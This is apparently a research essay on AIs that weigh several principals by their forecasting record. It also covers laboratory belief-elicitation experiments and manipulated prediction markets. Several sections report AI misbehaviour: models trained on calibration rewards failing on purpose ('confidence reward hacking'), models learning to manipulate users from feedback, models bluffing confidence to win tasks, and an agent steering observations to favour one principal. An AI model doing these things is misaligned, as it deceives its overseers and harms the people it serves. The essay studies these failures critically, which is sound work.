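In the first row, the agent asks a question whose answer it already knows, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids a question because it knows the answer would lower its score. Until someone tells it which career is right, it gives each one half weight, so it credits itself with 4.9 for the money.

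The real results depend on what counts as the right goal, which Armstrong and colleagues define as whatever the mother would say. They used the same idea to repair the process. The uninfluenceable agent's goal is what it would have learned by following a fixed default plan, here walking straight to the mother. In their example, an agent that must follow whatever instruction is in an envelope in an hour's time can write the instruction itself. If it must instead follow the instruction somebody would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging one.

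In the cake example, the weights would depend on the colour the cake would have had if the robot had stayed out of the kitchen. The robot could find that colour by cutting a dyed cake open and looking at the inside. Most events can't be checked this way. For example, an AI that advises two governments on interest rates can't observe what inflation would have been without its advice, and the governments will disagree about that as well.

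Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. The belief-weighted rule takes each principal's prior once, at the start. If Alice and Bob could restate their beliefs later, the robot could influence their answers by choosing what to show them and when to ask.

### What the correct rule still encourages

Whether an agent can rig a process depends on what the agent believes. In all three cases the child asks the same parents in the same way, and only the child's knowledge of their answers differs. Likewise, the belief-weighted rule is uninfluenceable for a robot that predicts by taking the weighted average of its principals' forecasts. A real AI would know things that neither Alice nor Bob knows, so its predictions could differ from that average.

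Suppose there are two sealed boxes with a ball in each. Alice is 90% sure that both balls are red, and Bob is 90% sure that both are green. Alice has 60% of the weight, and the robot can open only one box before it divides the cake. By the average forecast, it expects to score 27 whichever box it opens. Now suppose it knows that the first ball is red and the second is green. Opening the first box would raise Alice's weight to 93% and score 27.9, while opening the second would raise Bob's to 86% and score 25.7. So the robot opens the first box and gives Alice the cake. If it had opened both, the results would have cancelled out and it would have split the cake.

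Strictly, the weights should already reflect everything the robot has observed. But a language model learned most of what it knows in training, before Alice and Bob told it their beliefs, and it can't list all of that knowledge for them to make forecasts about. If an AI plans with its own knowledge but updates the weights using its principals' forecasts, it can therefore choose which of their disagreements to test, knowing whose forecast will be more accurate.

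Even without private knowledge, the robot has a reason to seek out events that its principals disagree about. If Alice's share is s, the robot's best score is the largest of 30s, 20 and 30(1 − s), which is highest when one principal has everything. So its expected score never falls, and often rises, when it observes an event that Alice and Bob forecast differently. Suppose Alice is 99% sure that an old lamp will light, and Bob is 99% sure that it won't. Nobody needs the lamp, but switching it on and giving the cake to whoever was right has an expected score of 29.7, compared with 20 for splitting the cake. The robot would switch the lamp on even if this lowered both principals' utility by 9, and both would approve in advance. Afterward, one of them would have 21 and the other −9, a total of 12, whereas splitting the cake would have given them a total of 40.

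The principals may also disagree about whether the robot should look. In the dyeing example, Bob expects only 18 from the correct rule because he isn't very confident of green. He would be better off with half a dyed cake, so he would be glad if the robot spoiled the evidence.

The correct rule removes the effect of the robot's actions only when the principals agree about what that effect is. Suppose a bottle is labelled "red dye". Alice is 99% sure that using it will make the cake red. Bob suspects that the label is wrong and thinks red is only 10% likely. Pouring the bottle over the cake tests who is right, and it scores 28.35, more than the 22.5 from leaving the cake alone. The robot therefore pours, and if the label is accurate, Alice gets the whole cake. Most actions that matter are more like this bottle than like a dye whose effect everyone agrees on. People who disagree about economic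 policy, for example, mostly disagree about what a policy would cause.

### A simulated robot on the ice

Desai and colleagues built a small simulation of an agent that follows the belief-weighted rule and whose two principals disagree about how reliably its moves work. The agent moves north, south, east or west on a grid that represents a frozen lake. The first principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it didn't choose. The agent always knows where it is.

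The agent has to plan for every weight share it might reach as well as every position on the grid. Desai and colleagues approximated this by solving the problem at 331 values of the share.

In the first test, the ice wasn't slippery. The agent set off toward goal 2, in the top right corner. After eight moves without slipping, it turned downward toward goal 1. In the second test, the ice was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had said this was impossible, so his weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

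They also estimated how much reward the losing principal expects, since a principal who expects nothing more from the agent might stop cooperating. At each point on the two routes, they ran 100 simulations in which the losing principal's beliefs were true and averaged the rewards. The second principal remained optimistic until the ninth frame, when his expected reward fell sharply. The first principal lost all hope as soon as the agent slipped. An agent that keeps heading toward one principal's goal while its weights shift toward the other's can therefore hide from the losing principal how badly things are going.

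Each move without a slip multiplies the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight moves, the ratio has grown by a factor of 5.96. If the two principals had started with equal weights, the first would now have 86% of the total weight.

A principal could get the same increase by lying. Suppose the first principal agrees that the agent will slip 20% of the time but claims that it never will. By his own beliefs, the chance of eight clean moves is 0.8⁸ = 0.168, and the first slip reduces his weight to zero. His expected weight is the same as if he were honest, since 0.168 × 5.96 = 1, as the earlier argument about lies over time requires. But if he is honest, the two principals agree about the ice and the weights never change. If the agent would then have gone to goal 2, the lie gives him about a 17% chance of a switch like the one in the simulation, and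 he is no worse off if it fails.

A more cautious liar could claim a 5% chance of slipping. Eight clean moves would then multiply his weight relative to the other principal's by 3.95, and each slip would divide it by four instead of reducing it to zero.

Desai and colleagues confirmed in simulation that the agent settles the bet as the theorem predicts, but they didn't test whether the principals or the agent could manipulate the bet. They set both principals' beliefs themselves, and in each test one of the two was exactly right. Neither principal could misreport their beliefs or act on the lake, and the agent couldn't make the ice more or less slippery.

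### Learning from the score by trial and error

Desai and colleagues' agent calculated its plan from the principals' beliefs. Developers instead train most current AI systems by trial and error, rewarding behaviour that scores well. Training this way changes the incentives even if the formula is correct.

Suppose developers train the robot on many cakes and reward it with its score on each one, computed from rescaled weights and the principals' forecasts of 90% and 40%. If the weights account for the dye, a dyed cake always scores 20, a naturally red one scores 20.8 and a naturally green one scores 25.7, so the robot learns to leave the cakes alone. If the weights ignore the dye, a cake dyed green always scores 25.7, and the robot learns to dye them all green unless nearly every cake is already green.

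Using the belief-weighted rule as the reward without rescaling is worse, because the probabilities in it lower the score after every informative observation. A naturally red cake scores 13.5 and a naturally green one scores 9, while a dyed one scores 20 because both principals were certain of its colour. The robot therefore learns to dye every cake, which makes the colour uninformative. Critch and Russell's theorem compares actions that follow the same history, so it doesn't justify comparing scores from different histories.

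A robot trained on real events also ends up behaving like the robot that knew what was in the boxes. If cakes from one bakery usually come out the way Alice predicts, the robot can learn this from its rewards, without being given a forecast or told to manipulate anything, and choose that bakery when she already has more weight.

Hudson lists several other ways this could happen without anyone planning it. A model might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, developers or markets might keep the models whose forecasts come true, or a model trained on historical data might apply its habits in a world it can influence.

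*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes experiments in which a language model was trained on simulated users' ratings of its answers. During training, the model learned manipulative strategies aimed at particular users, such as encouraging self-destructive habits or steering users away from actions that would have led to bad ratings. Standard evaluations might not have detected this. A trained model that asked its principals how satisfied they were, and weighed their answers, would have the same opportunity to manipulate them.

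### Models that fail on purpose so that their forecasts come true

The closest tests of an AI that steers events to match its forecasts come from work on language models' confidence. Developers want these models to say how likely their answers are to be right, so they reward them for accurate confidence. But the model also writes the answer, so it can make its confidence perfectly accurate by giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0%.

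Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens. They trained three small models on question-answering and mathematics problems under a range of rewards. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters.

| Reward | Easy BigMath problems | Easy DeepMath problems | Hard HotpotQA-Modified questions |
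|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 95.4% | 53.1% | 21.0% |
| Logarithmic score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Quadratic score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct answer (1) plus logarithmic score | 93.9% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Correct answer (1) plus twice the quadratic score | 95.3% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Correct answer (1) plus the quadratic score | 95.3% | 51.1% | 20.3% |

With a proper scoring rule alone, the model gave almost no right answers, even though it could solve almost every easy problem. Some of its answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

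The other rows depend on how large the score is compared with the reward for being right. If an honest model has a chance p of answering correctly, it expects p for correctness and loses k × p(1 − p) through the quadratic score, where k is the score's weight. With k = 2, the total is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by failing on purpose and getting zero. With k = 1, the total is p², so a higher chance of being right always raises the expected reward. For the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%, and accuracy on the hard questions fell further, as the theory predicts. On HotpotQA-Modified, both the k = 2 quadratic reward and the logarithmic reward lowered accuracy proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones, so overall accuracy could hide much of the damage if most of the questions were easy.

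Tan and colleagues call a reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions. Higher confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one, honest confidence must earn the most, and an honest model's expected reward must rise with its chance of being right. The third condition is nearly the same as the one Shi and colleagues required of a scoring rule that never rewards sabotage. In nearly every test, all of the rewards that met the three conditions, at least in their weaker form, kept accuracy close to the level reached by training for correct answers alone.

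Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had noticed the problem earlier in the year. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, they trained agents that search the web and state their confidence. They point out that when the quadratic score and the correctness reward have equal weight, right and wrong answers both earn zero if given with 0% confidence. They call this the "safe failure" loophole. Their own reward is always at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. It cut errors in confidence by up to 68% and kept accuracy competitive.

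Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the loophole is less serious than it sounds, since the equal-weight reward caused little loss of accuracy in their tests. Differentiating the reward that Xuan and colleagues propose shows that honest confidence earns the most only if the bonus for confidence in right answers and the penalty for confidence in wrong ones have the same coefficient.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a language-model agent to play ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and to state at each step how likely it was to finish the task. The reward gave equal weight to success and to a quadratic score for the forecast, with small bonuses for correct formatting and for keeping confidence away from 0% and 100%. The untrained agent finished 20.1% of its tasks, and agents trained with four versions of this reward finished between 18.9%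 and 20.3%. With training, average calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual success, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. In a second game, TextWorld, success rose from 14.6% to 26.2%.

This fits Tan and colleagues' theory, because the main part of the reward has the p² form, which never gives the agent an incentive to fail. It is weaker evidence that such agents are safe in general, because Hathidara trained each version only once, for 120 rounds, and the agent couldn't choose easier tasks. Much of the improvement in ALFWorld came from the agent learning that it usually fails, which lowered its average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

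These repairs depend on everyone agreeing about what counts as success. A maths answer is right or wrong, and an extra reward for being right keeps the model trying. But when the robot gives Alice the cake, it has succeeded by her standards and failed by Bob's. The developers would have to define success through the priority weights, which the forecasts determine.

### Do models know enough about themselves to steer?

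The theory of steering assumes that a forecaster knows how its own actions will turn out, but tests suggest that language models often don't. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents that had just finished a task how likely they were to have succeeded. Gemini's average estimate was 77%, but it had succeeded 22% of the time.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would give in to a user who pushed back. The correlation was only 0.04. Showing a model the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Training a model on its own record taught it to make some narrow predictions, but also changed the behaviour the model was meant to predict.

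So a current model probably wouldn't work out by itself that it could gain by making its forecasts come true. But training can teach a model to do this even if the model never works that out. Tan and colleagues' models failed on purpose because failing earned more reward, whether or not they could have explained it.

Models, like principals, can overstate their forecasts to gain influence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model learned its true chance of getting each task right, then chose what confidence to show a user, who decided whether to delegate the task to it. In the situations where the theory predicted that the model would always bluff, it bluffed 72% of the time on average. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to pessimism, since the model estimated that a confident report had a 68% chance of winning the task when the true chance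 was 100%. A model that judged its user more accurately might bluff more often.

None of these experiments gave a model several principals to rank. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for research on self-fulfilling AI forecasts and predicts that their influence on society will grow as the forecasts improve. Researchers could test the careless rule directly with few resources. They could train a model to divide simulated cakes, give it dye, compute the weights from the colour it ends up seeing, and count how often it uses the dye.

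## Experiments on people who report beliefs with a stake in the answer

Working out which lies would help Alice took some effort, and real people might never find them. They might also misreport when they have nothing to gain. Economists have tested both possibilities in the laboratory by paying people for stating probabilities. Their subjects didn't share an AI, and in most of these experiments nobody acted on the forecasts, so the results show how people respond to payment rules, not how they would compete over an AI's priorities.

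### A prize paid in lottery chances

The draw for the cake made it best for Alice to report honestly, whatever her attitude to risk, because she only wanted the better of two results to be as likely as possible. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) uses the same idea by setting a forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize equal to her quadratic score. The rule did better than the ordinary quadratic rule in early experiments, and many economists adopted it.

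Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report honestly under it. Their subjects were Pittsburgh undergraduates, about 60 in each group. The experimenters told the subjects how likely a red urn was, for example 8 chances in 10, and then chose a red or a blue urn at random. The subjects then stated how likely they thought a red urn was, so they only had to repeat the number to answer correctly. The prize was $8.

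| Report, when the true chance of red is 80% | Chance of the prize if the urn is red | Chance of the prize if it is blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Subjects earn slightly more on average by reporting honestly. A subject who believes 80% but reports 70% lowers their chance of winning the $8 prize by one percentage point, an average loss of 8 cents, but is much more likely to win if the urn turns out to be blue.

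The first group learned that honest reports gave them the best chance of winning, and they could see the chances in the two middle columns for any report they considered. They still gave a false number 41.5% of the time, and 85% of them did so at least once in ten rounds. Their false reports were off by 16.7 percentage points on average. When the true chance wasn't 50%, 28% of reports erred toward 50%, and 17% erred toward the nearer extreme. Some subjects explained afterward that reporting 50% gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

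Danz and colleagues then changed only what subjects knew about the payment.

| What subjects learned about the payment | False reports overall | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty gives the best chance of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| The same, and a description in words of how the prize is drawn | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The same, and the chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
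| All of this, and a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Subjects reported less honestly the more they knew about the figures, unless they also had a calculator to combine them. Without the figures, subjects' errors no longer leaned toward 50%. Another group began without the figures but saw after each round what their reports had earned. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

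From the reports where the true chance wasn't 50%, Danz and colleagues estimate that the task itself caused about 38% of the first group's errors. They attribute about 25% to trouble combining the two chances and the remaining 37% to something else about the incentives. Evidently, people can fail to see that honesty is their best strategy even when the rule makes it so. Li's stricter standard of obvious honesty is meant to address this problem.

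The finding has held up so far, though mostly on the same evidence. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the pull toward the centre in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* by reanalysing the original data, which checks the statistics but adds no new subjects. Danz and colleagues repeated the comparison online with the quadratic rule, paid in money. When the true chance wasn't 50%, 39.2% of reports were false with the figures and 25.6% without them. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and another lottery-based method with simple unpaid questions. They found that the theoretical advantages of the paid methods don't always lead to better data, according to 190researchblog's summary in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*

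*Applying Quadratic Scoring Rule transparently in multiple choice settings* seems to point the other way. It reports that subjects understood the quadratic rule only after the experimenters changed how the scores were displayed and gave them a short learning period. But the subjects who reported 50% to be sure of a 75% chance had understood their payoffs, so people can understand a payment rule and still not want to report their true beliefs under it.

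### What shading would do to a principal's weight

Danz and colleagues fitted a simple model in which each report is a mixture of the true probability and 50%. They estimate that people report about 71% on average when they know the probability is 80%, and about 67% when they know it is 70%.

These numbers are close to the best misreports for a principal with logarithmic utility. Suppose an AI divides computing time by weight share under the belief-weighted rule, Alice and Bob have equal shares, and Bob reports 50%. Alice's best report is 72% if she believes 80%, and 64% if she believes 70%. So if she reported 71%, the AI's designers couldn't tell whether she was gaming the rule or felt uneasy about making a bold forecast. Unlike the students in Pittsburgh, who lost slightly by misreporting, Alice gains slightly.

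A principal who habitually shaded their reports would lose much more over time. If Alice believed that each of 100 independent events was 80% likely and always reported 71%, she would expect to end up with about an eighth of the weight she would have had by reporting honestly. Shading also hides disagreements that the AI is supposed to settle. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the cake is red and Bob is 80% sure that it is green. If they report honestly, the robot makes the bet, which is worth 24 to each of them. If both shade their reports toward 50% by 16.7 points, Alice reports about a 63% chance of red and Bob about 37%. The robot then splits every cake, and each gets 20.

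In a second experiment by Danz and colleagues, shading hid a real difference in beliefs. They repeated a well-known study of gender and competition with students in Santa Barbara, who added up numbers for money and then stated how likely they were to have come first in a group of four. Among the 74 subjects who saw no figures for the payment, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. Among the 68 who saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. Men had more to shade because their beliefs were further from the middle.

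The simplest remedy in these experiments was to tell people less about the payment rule. This suits a laboratory, where only one of the 60 subjects who saw no figures asked for the exact rule afterward. But a government or company with a stake in a shared AI would have analysts who would quickly work out the formula.

### Money riding on the event

Danz and colleagues' subjects cared about the urn's colour only because of the prize for their forecast, whereas a principal usually has other reasons to care what happens. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested how such a stake affects reports. They recruited 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, and asked them about 30 events that depended on the roll of two ten-sided dice. Subjects could calculate the events' chances, which ranged from 3% to 90%. For each event, a subject picked one of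 149 pairs of payments, with one payment due if the event happened and the other if it didn't. The pairs came from the quadratic rule, so each choice amounted to reporting a probability. At the end, a roll of the dice settled one of the events, and everyone received their payment for it.

The choice of country made large payments affordable. Subjects in the control group could earn at most 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary. A third group imagined the larger payments but received a fixed fee.

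Two more groups had a stake in the event, a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if it happened, whatever they forecast. Someone who didn't mind risk would ignore the bonus and report honestly. A risk-averse person would report a lower probability as insurance, to get more if the event didn't happen and the bonus was lost. The last two groups could create their own stake by betting up to 2,000 francs on the event, at odds that returned either two or four times the bet.

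Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to each group's reports. For the simplest events, the curves give these values:

| Group | Typical report when the true chance is 25% | Typical report when the true chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 31% | 84% |
| Ten times the payment | 43% | 67% |
| Imagined payment | 27% | 88% |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs if the event happens | 32% | 79% |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs if the event happens | 32% | 74% |
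| May bet on the event, returning double | 36% | 78% |
| May bet on the event, returning four times | 33% | 73% |

The second row shows that larger payments made the reports much worse, although laboratory payments are usually criticized as too small to make people careful. Armantier and Treich explain this by relative risk aversion that increases with the amount at stake. The group with imagined payments came closest to the truth on average, but its reports were noisier, and its members more often ranked a likelier event below a less likely one.

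The bonus moved reports in the predicted direction, but less than predicted. In theory, given the experiment's payments, a risk-averse subject with the 2,000-franc bonus should report honestly when the true chance is 25% and too low a figure above that. With the 8,000-franc bonus, every report should be too low. Reports in both groups were too high for unlikely events, and became too low only when the true chance passed about 43% with the smaller bonus and 39% with the larger, compared with 48% in the control group. The 8,000-franc bonus, twice the largest possible forecast payment, lowered the report for a very likely event by about 10 points and barely changed the report for an unlikely one.

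The theory predicts that someone who bets part of their money, but not all of it, will report the same probability whatever they believe, 50% if the bet returns double and 25% if it returns four times as much. This is because they adjust the bet to suit their beliefs and use the forecast only to balance their winnings. The results partly fit this prediction. Reports from subjects who could bet rose less steeply with the true chance than the control group's, and those who bet more on an event tended to understate its probability more. But the reports were far from constant, and people bet on unlikely events and kept money back on likely ones.

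Risk aversion can't be the whole explanation, even for the control group. Some events had the same chances as the simple ones but were harder to work out, such as the sum of two dice falling in a certain range. For a 90% chance, the fitted report was 76% for these events and 84% for the simple ones, although someone who maximised expected utility would treat the two alike. Danz and colleagues also found that more risk-averse subjects were no more likely to shade their reports, under either the lottery payment or the quadratic one. Whatever the cause, shading gets worse when the question is hard, and an AI's principals would mostly be forecasting things harder to work out than dice rolls.

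Principals who compete for weight share have a stake in the event even if they care only about their share. Under the weighted-score mechanism, Bob's score counts against Alice. If Bob gives red a 10% chance, he scores 0.19 when the cake is red and 0.99 when it is green, so his score hurts Alice less when the cake is red, whatever she reports. If she is risk-averse, she has the same reason as Armantier and Treich's subjects to understate the probability of red.

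Armantier and Treich warn that outside the laboratory, stakes are likely to be far larger than any payment for a forecast, and that whoever collects the forecasts usually can't see those stakes. A government that shares an AI and holds a large stock of inflation-linked debt would have such a stake. But a government or a big company can absorb losses that would worry a student, so it may be closer to the principal who values every extra unit equally, whose best lie is to overstate when its share is small. None of these experiments gave anyone a reason to overstate, so they can't show whether people would find that lie.

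### Hedging with a false forecast

People might also state a false belief to insure against a bad result in another decision. *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) tested for this with 282 students in London and Copenhagen.

Blanco and colleagues' first game was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves before the other. Subjects decided what they would do as second mover if the first mover cooperated, then estimated how many of the others would cooperate in that position, and finally chose their own move as first mover. Someone who cooperates as first mover risks being exploited, and could insure against this by stating a pessimistic estimate. Thirty subjects were paid for both the game and the estimate, so they could hedge in this way. Another thirty were paid for only one of the two, chosen at random, so they could not. The two groups behaved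 alike, so there was no sign of hedging. In 2008, when they had only evidence of this kind, Blanco and colleagues wrote that their results gave confidence in the usual methods.

Blanco and colleagues then tried a game in which the opportunity to hedge was obvious. Two players each choose A or B and win a sum of money if they choose the same letter. Each also guesses the other's choice and wins the same sum for a correct guess. A player who hedges by choosing A and guessing B is certain to win exactly once, while a player who chooses A and guesses A wins twice or not at all. They calculate that a moderately risk-averse player should hedge unless they are more than about 70% sure of the other's choice.

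This time, a sizable share of the players stated a belief that contradicted their own choice, and many explained their reasoning in a questionnaire afterward. Some had noticed that they could hedge but decided against it because they preferred the chance of winning twice. Others wrote that they expected their partners to hedge and chose their own moves accordingly, so the false reports also affected people who reported honestly. The stable pair of lies about the cake likewise depends on each principal expecting the other's lie.

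The two games suggest that people exploit a gap in a payment rule when they can see it. The cake example is closer to the second game, because Alice can easily see that passing two-thirds of the weight wins her everything. In the first game, the incentive to hedge was also small, so Blanco and colleagues can't tell whether subjects missed the opportunity or didn't think it worth taking. Their subjects each played for one session, so they couldn't learn over months which false reports worked, and they didn't lose influence later for lying.

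Their remedy of paying for only one of the two tasks would be hard to copy in a shared AI. In the experiment, the forecast and the game earn separate sums of money, and a coin can decide between them. A principal's forecast earns priority weight, which is worth something only because of the AI's later decisions. (The remedy wasn't perfect in the laboratory either. A few subjects contradicted themselves under it on purpose, because being right in exactly one task gave them a known 50% chance of winning and they disliked not knowing their odds.)

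### Correcting for other people's false reports

Alice's lies do less harm if others can recognize them and adjust, as Bob did when he answered her false report about the cake with a false report of his own.

Markets make such corrections simple, because anyone who thinks a price is wrong can trade against it. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) ran a laboratory market in which they gave some traders a reason to push the price up. These traders made higher offers, but the others allowed for this when deciding which trades to accept, and prices were as accurate as in markets without manipulators. Blanco and colleagues mention a milder test by Haruvy and co-authors, who asked people trading in an experimental asset market to predict its prices. The traders' predictions were about as accurate as those of observers who didn't trade and were paid only for accuracy.

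Both results are less reassuring for an AI with a few principals. Bob's correction left the AI with two false forecasts instead of one. A market price can stay accurate because a trader who corrects it profits from being right, whereas Bob gains from getting the cake, whether or not his forecast is accurate.

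## What prediction markets and forecasting contests show

Traders in a prediction market buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, such as $1 if a candidate wins, so a contract's price works as a probability. Money in these markets behaves much like priority weight. It moves to traders whose forecasts come true, who can then bet more and pull the next price closer to their own view.

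In one simple case, a prediction market matches the belief-weighted rule exactly. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $50, and Alice thinks an event is 80% likely while Bob thinks it is 40% likely. Both have logarithmic utility and take the price as given, so each does best to divide their money between the two outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities. Alice spends $40 on contracts that pay $1 if the event happens and $10 on contracts that pay $1 if it doesn't, while Bob spends $20 and $30. The two sides balance when a contract on the event costs 60 cents. If the event happens, Alice has $66.67 and Bob has $33.33, the same split the belief-weighted rule would give. If they again hold beliefs of 80% and 40% about the next event, its price will be 67 cents.

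It isn't clear whether any company has deployed an AI that ranks its principals by their forecasting record. Desai and colleagues' agent did so only on a simulated lake, and the language models that Yang and colleagues tested took their weights from outside. Prediction markets are the nearest working analogue, and a large one. Polymarket alone handled about $7 billion of trades in 2024, according to Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*

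Prediction markets differ from the belief-weighted rule in two ways. No AI acts for the winners, so a trader who makes $20,000 gets only the money and no say in what happens to anyone else. Traders can also leave with their winnings, or stay out of any market that looks easy to fix. Bob can't do either, because the belief-weighted rule scores him on everything the AI observes, including a cake that Alice had a chance to tamper with.

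### Bets on things that somebody could change

On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a quarterly earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), users of Polymarket and its rival Kalshi had bet about $84,000 on which words people would say during the call. Armstrong openly steered the outcome, and whether he had money on it made no difference to anyone who had bet against "Web3". Eliaz and Spiegler's limit ties the safe stake to what it costs a bettor to interfere. Saying five words costs nothing, so the safe stake is zero if the speaker can bet.

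Someone may have tampered with a Paris weather sensor to win bets on Polymarket. The site took bets on the city's highest temperature each day and settled them from one sensor that the French weather agency, Météo-France, kept near a runway at Charles de Gaulle airport. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that the sensor jumped to 22°C on the evening of 6 April 2026, after an afternoon that averaged 18°C, and reached 22°C again on 15 April. A winning bet on the first day paid $14,000, and one on the second paid $20,000.

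ITC.ua's *Найгарячіша ставка* (2026), a Ukrainian article on Bloomberg's reporting, attributes both wins to one trader. On one of the two days, the trader bet a little over $119 when the market price implied a 1% chance of the result, and made more than $21,000. The temperature reading rose five degrees in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped sharply, and no other station around Paris recorded a similar change. The trader later deleted their account.

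Nobody disputes the readings or the bets, and Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police. Tampering was only a suspicion when Kennedy and colleagues wrote in late April. Members of a weather forum guessed that somebody had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody had confirmed the cause. If they were right, the market paid out on a false observation, just as the belief-weighted rule would credit Alice if a faulty camera made the cake look red. Any tampering could also have hurt people with no part in the bet, since pilots and controllers rely on airport readings for take-offs and landings.

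In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, pitchers for the Cleveland Guardians, accusing them of taking money to make other people's bets win. Online sportsbooks accept bets on single pitches, such as how fast the next one will be. According to the Justice Department's *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting* (2025), Clase began agreeing with bettors around May 2023 on what he would throw, and he threw many of those pitches into the dirt so that umpires would call them balls. Prosecutors say Ortiz joined in June 2025 and threw two balls as agreed. The bettors allegedly won at least $400,000 on Clase's pitches and $60,000 on Ortiz's.

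The bettors allegedly promised each player $5,000 for Ortiz's first rigged pitch and $7,000 for his second. The bribes total $24,000, leaving the bettors more than half of the $60,000. Clase had a five-year, $20 million contract, but a single bad pitch hardly affects a season's results, so even that salary did little to discourage one. Eliaz and Spiegler's result about betting on a third person's actions doesn't cover secret payments like these.

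Prosecutors added at least five games to the case in February 2026 and cited text messages in which, they said, Clase used words like "rooster" and "chicken" as code, according to Bloomberg Law's *MLB Pitcher Used 'Rooster' Texts to Tip Off Bettors, US Says* (2026). Defence lawyers answered that the messages were literally about the birds, because Clase is interested in cockfighting, which is legal in his native Dominican Republic, according to KSL's *Fate of Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz* (2026). Both players pleaded not guilty. The rigging was still an allegation on 3 December 2026, when the jury foreperson told the judge that jurors had reached an impasse. The judge told them to resume the following Monday, as the Associated Press reported in *Jury in betting trial of Guardians' pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz* (2026).

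The fourth case has more to do with inside knowledge than with control. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who had helped plan the operation, allegedly bet more than $33,000 on Polymarket beforehand and won nearly $410,000. He has pleaded not guilty, according to CoinGeek's *Prediction markets under fire as insiders game the system* (2026). The authorities accuse him of misusing secret information, and nobody claims that he made the raid happen, but the alleged bet was a forecast of something he was helping to carry out. The belief-weighted rule would reward that forecast for the same reason it rewards Bob for expecting a warm kitchen when he plans to turn on the oven himself.

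### How the cases came to light

In each case, something looked odd to outsiders. Members of a French climate association noticed the temperature spikes. Major League Baseball says it contacted federal law enforcement when it began investigating unusual betting (Fox Sports, *Ex-Guardians Pitchers Emmanuel Clase, Luis Ortiz Begin Federal Fraud Trial*, 2026). Reporters and social media users spotted the bets on Maduro.

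Polymarket presented Van Dyke's arrest as proof that its system works, and Kalshi's chief executive has similarly argued that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*, 2026). Popular Information's *Polymarket celebrates insider trading scandal* (2026) argues the opposite. Van Dyke opened a new account and immediately placed large bets on a few closely related contracts. He had even registered with his personal email address (Rascoe and Allyn, *U.S. looks into regulating prediction market sites like Kalshi and Polymarket*, 2026). If he had spread smaller bets over several established accounts, or passed the information to somebody else, investigators might never have found him.

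The second view fits the evidence better. Most Polymarket traders trade anonymously through cryptocurrency wallets, and Rascoe and Allyn said in April that other suspiciously well-timed bets on military strikes and the fall of governments had led to no charges. By August, Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026). Those referrals are a better measure of suspicion than one arrest, but they include only the traders Polymarket noticed.

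The known cases also lean toward unlikely outcomes, because these return the most per dollar and attract the most attention. If the Paris trader had instead picked a day when the market gave 22°C a 40% chance, and had warmed the sensor by one degree, the reading would have looked normal. But making $21,000 would have taken a stake of $14,000 rather than $119, and a bet of that size might have moved the price and drawn attention by itself. So we can't use these cases to estimate how often people steer outcomes, though they do show how little it can take.

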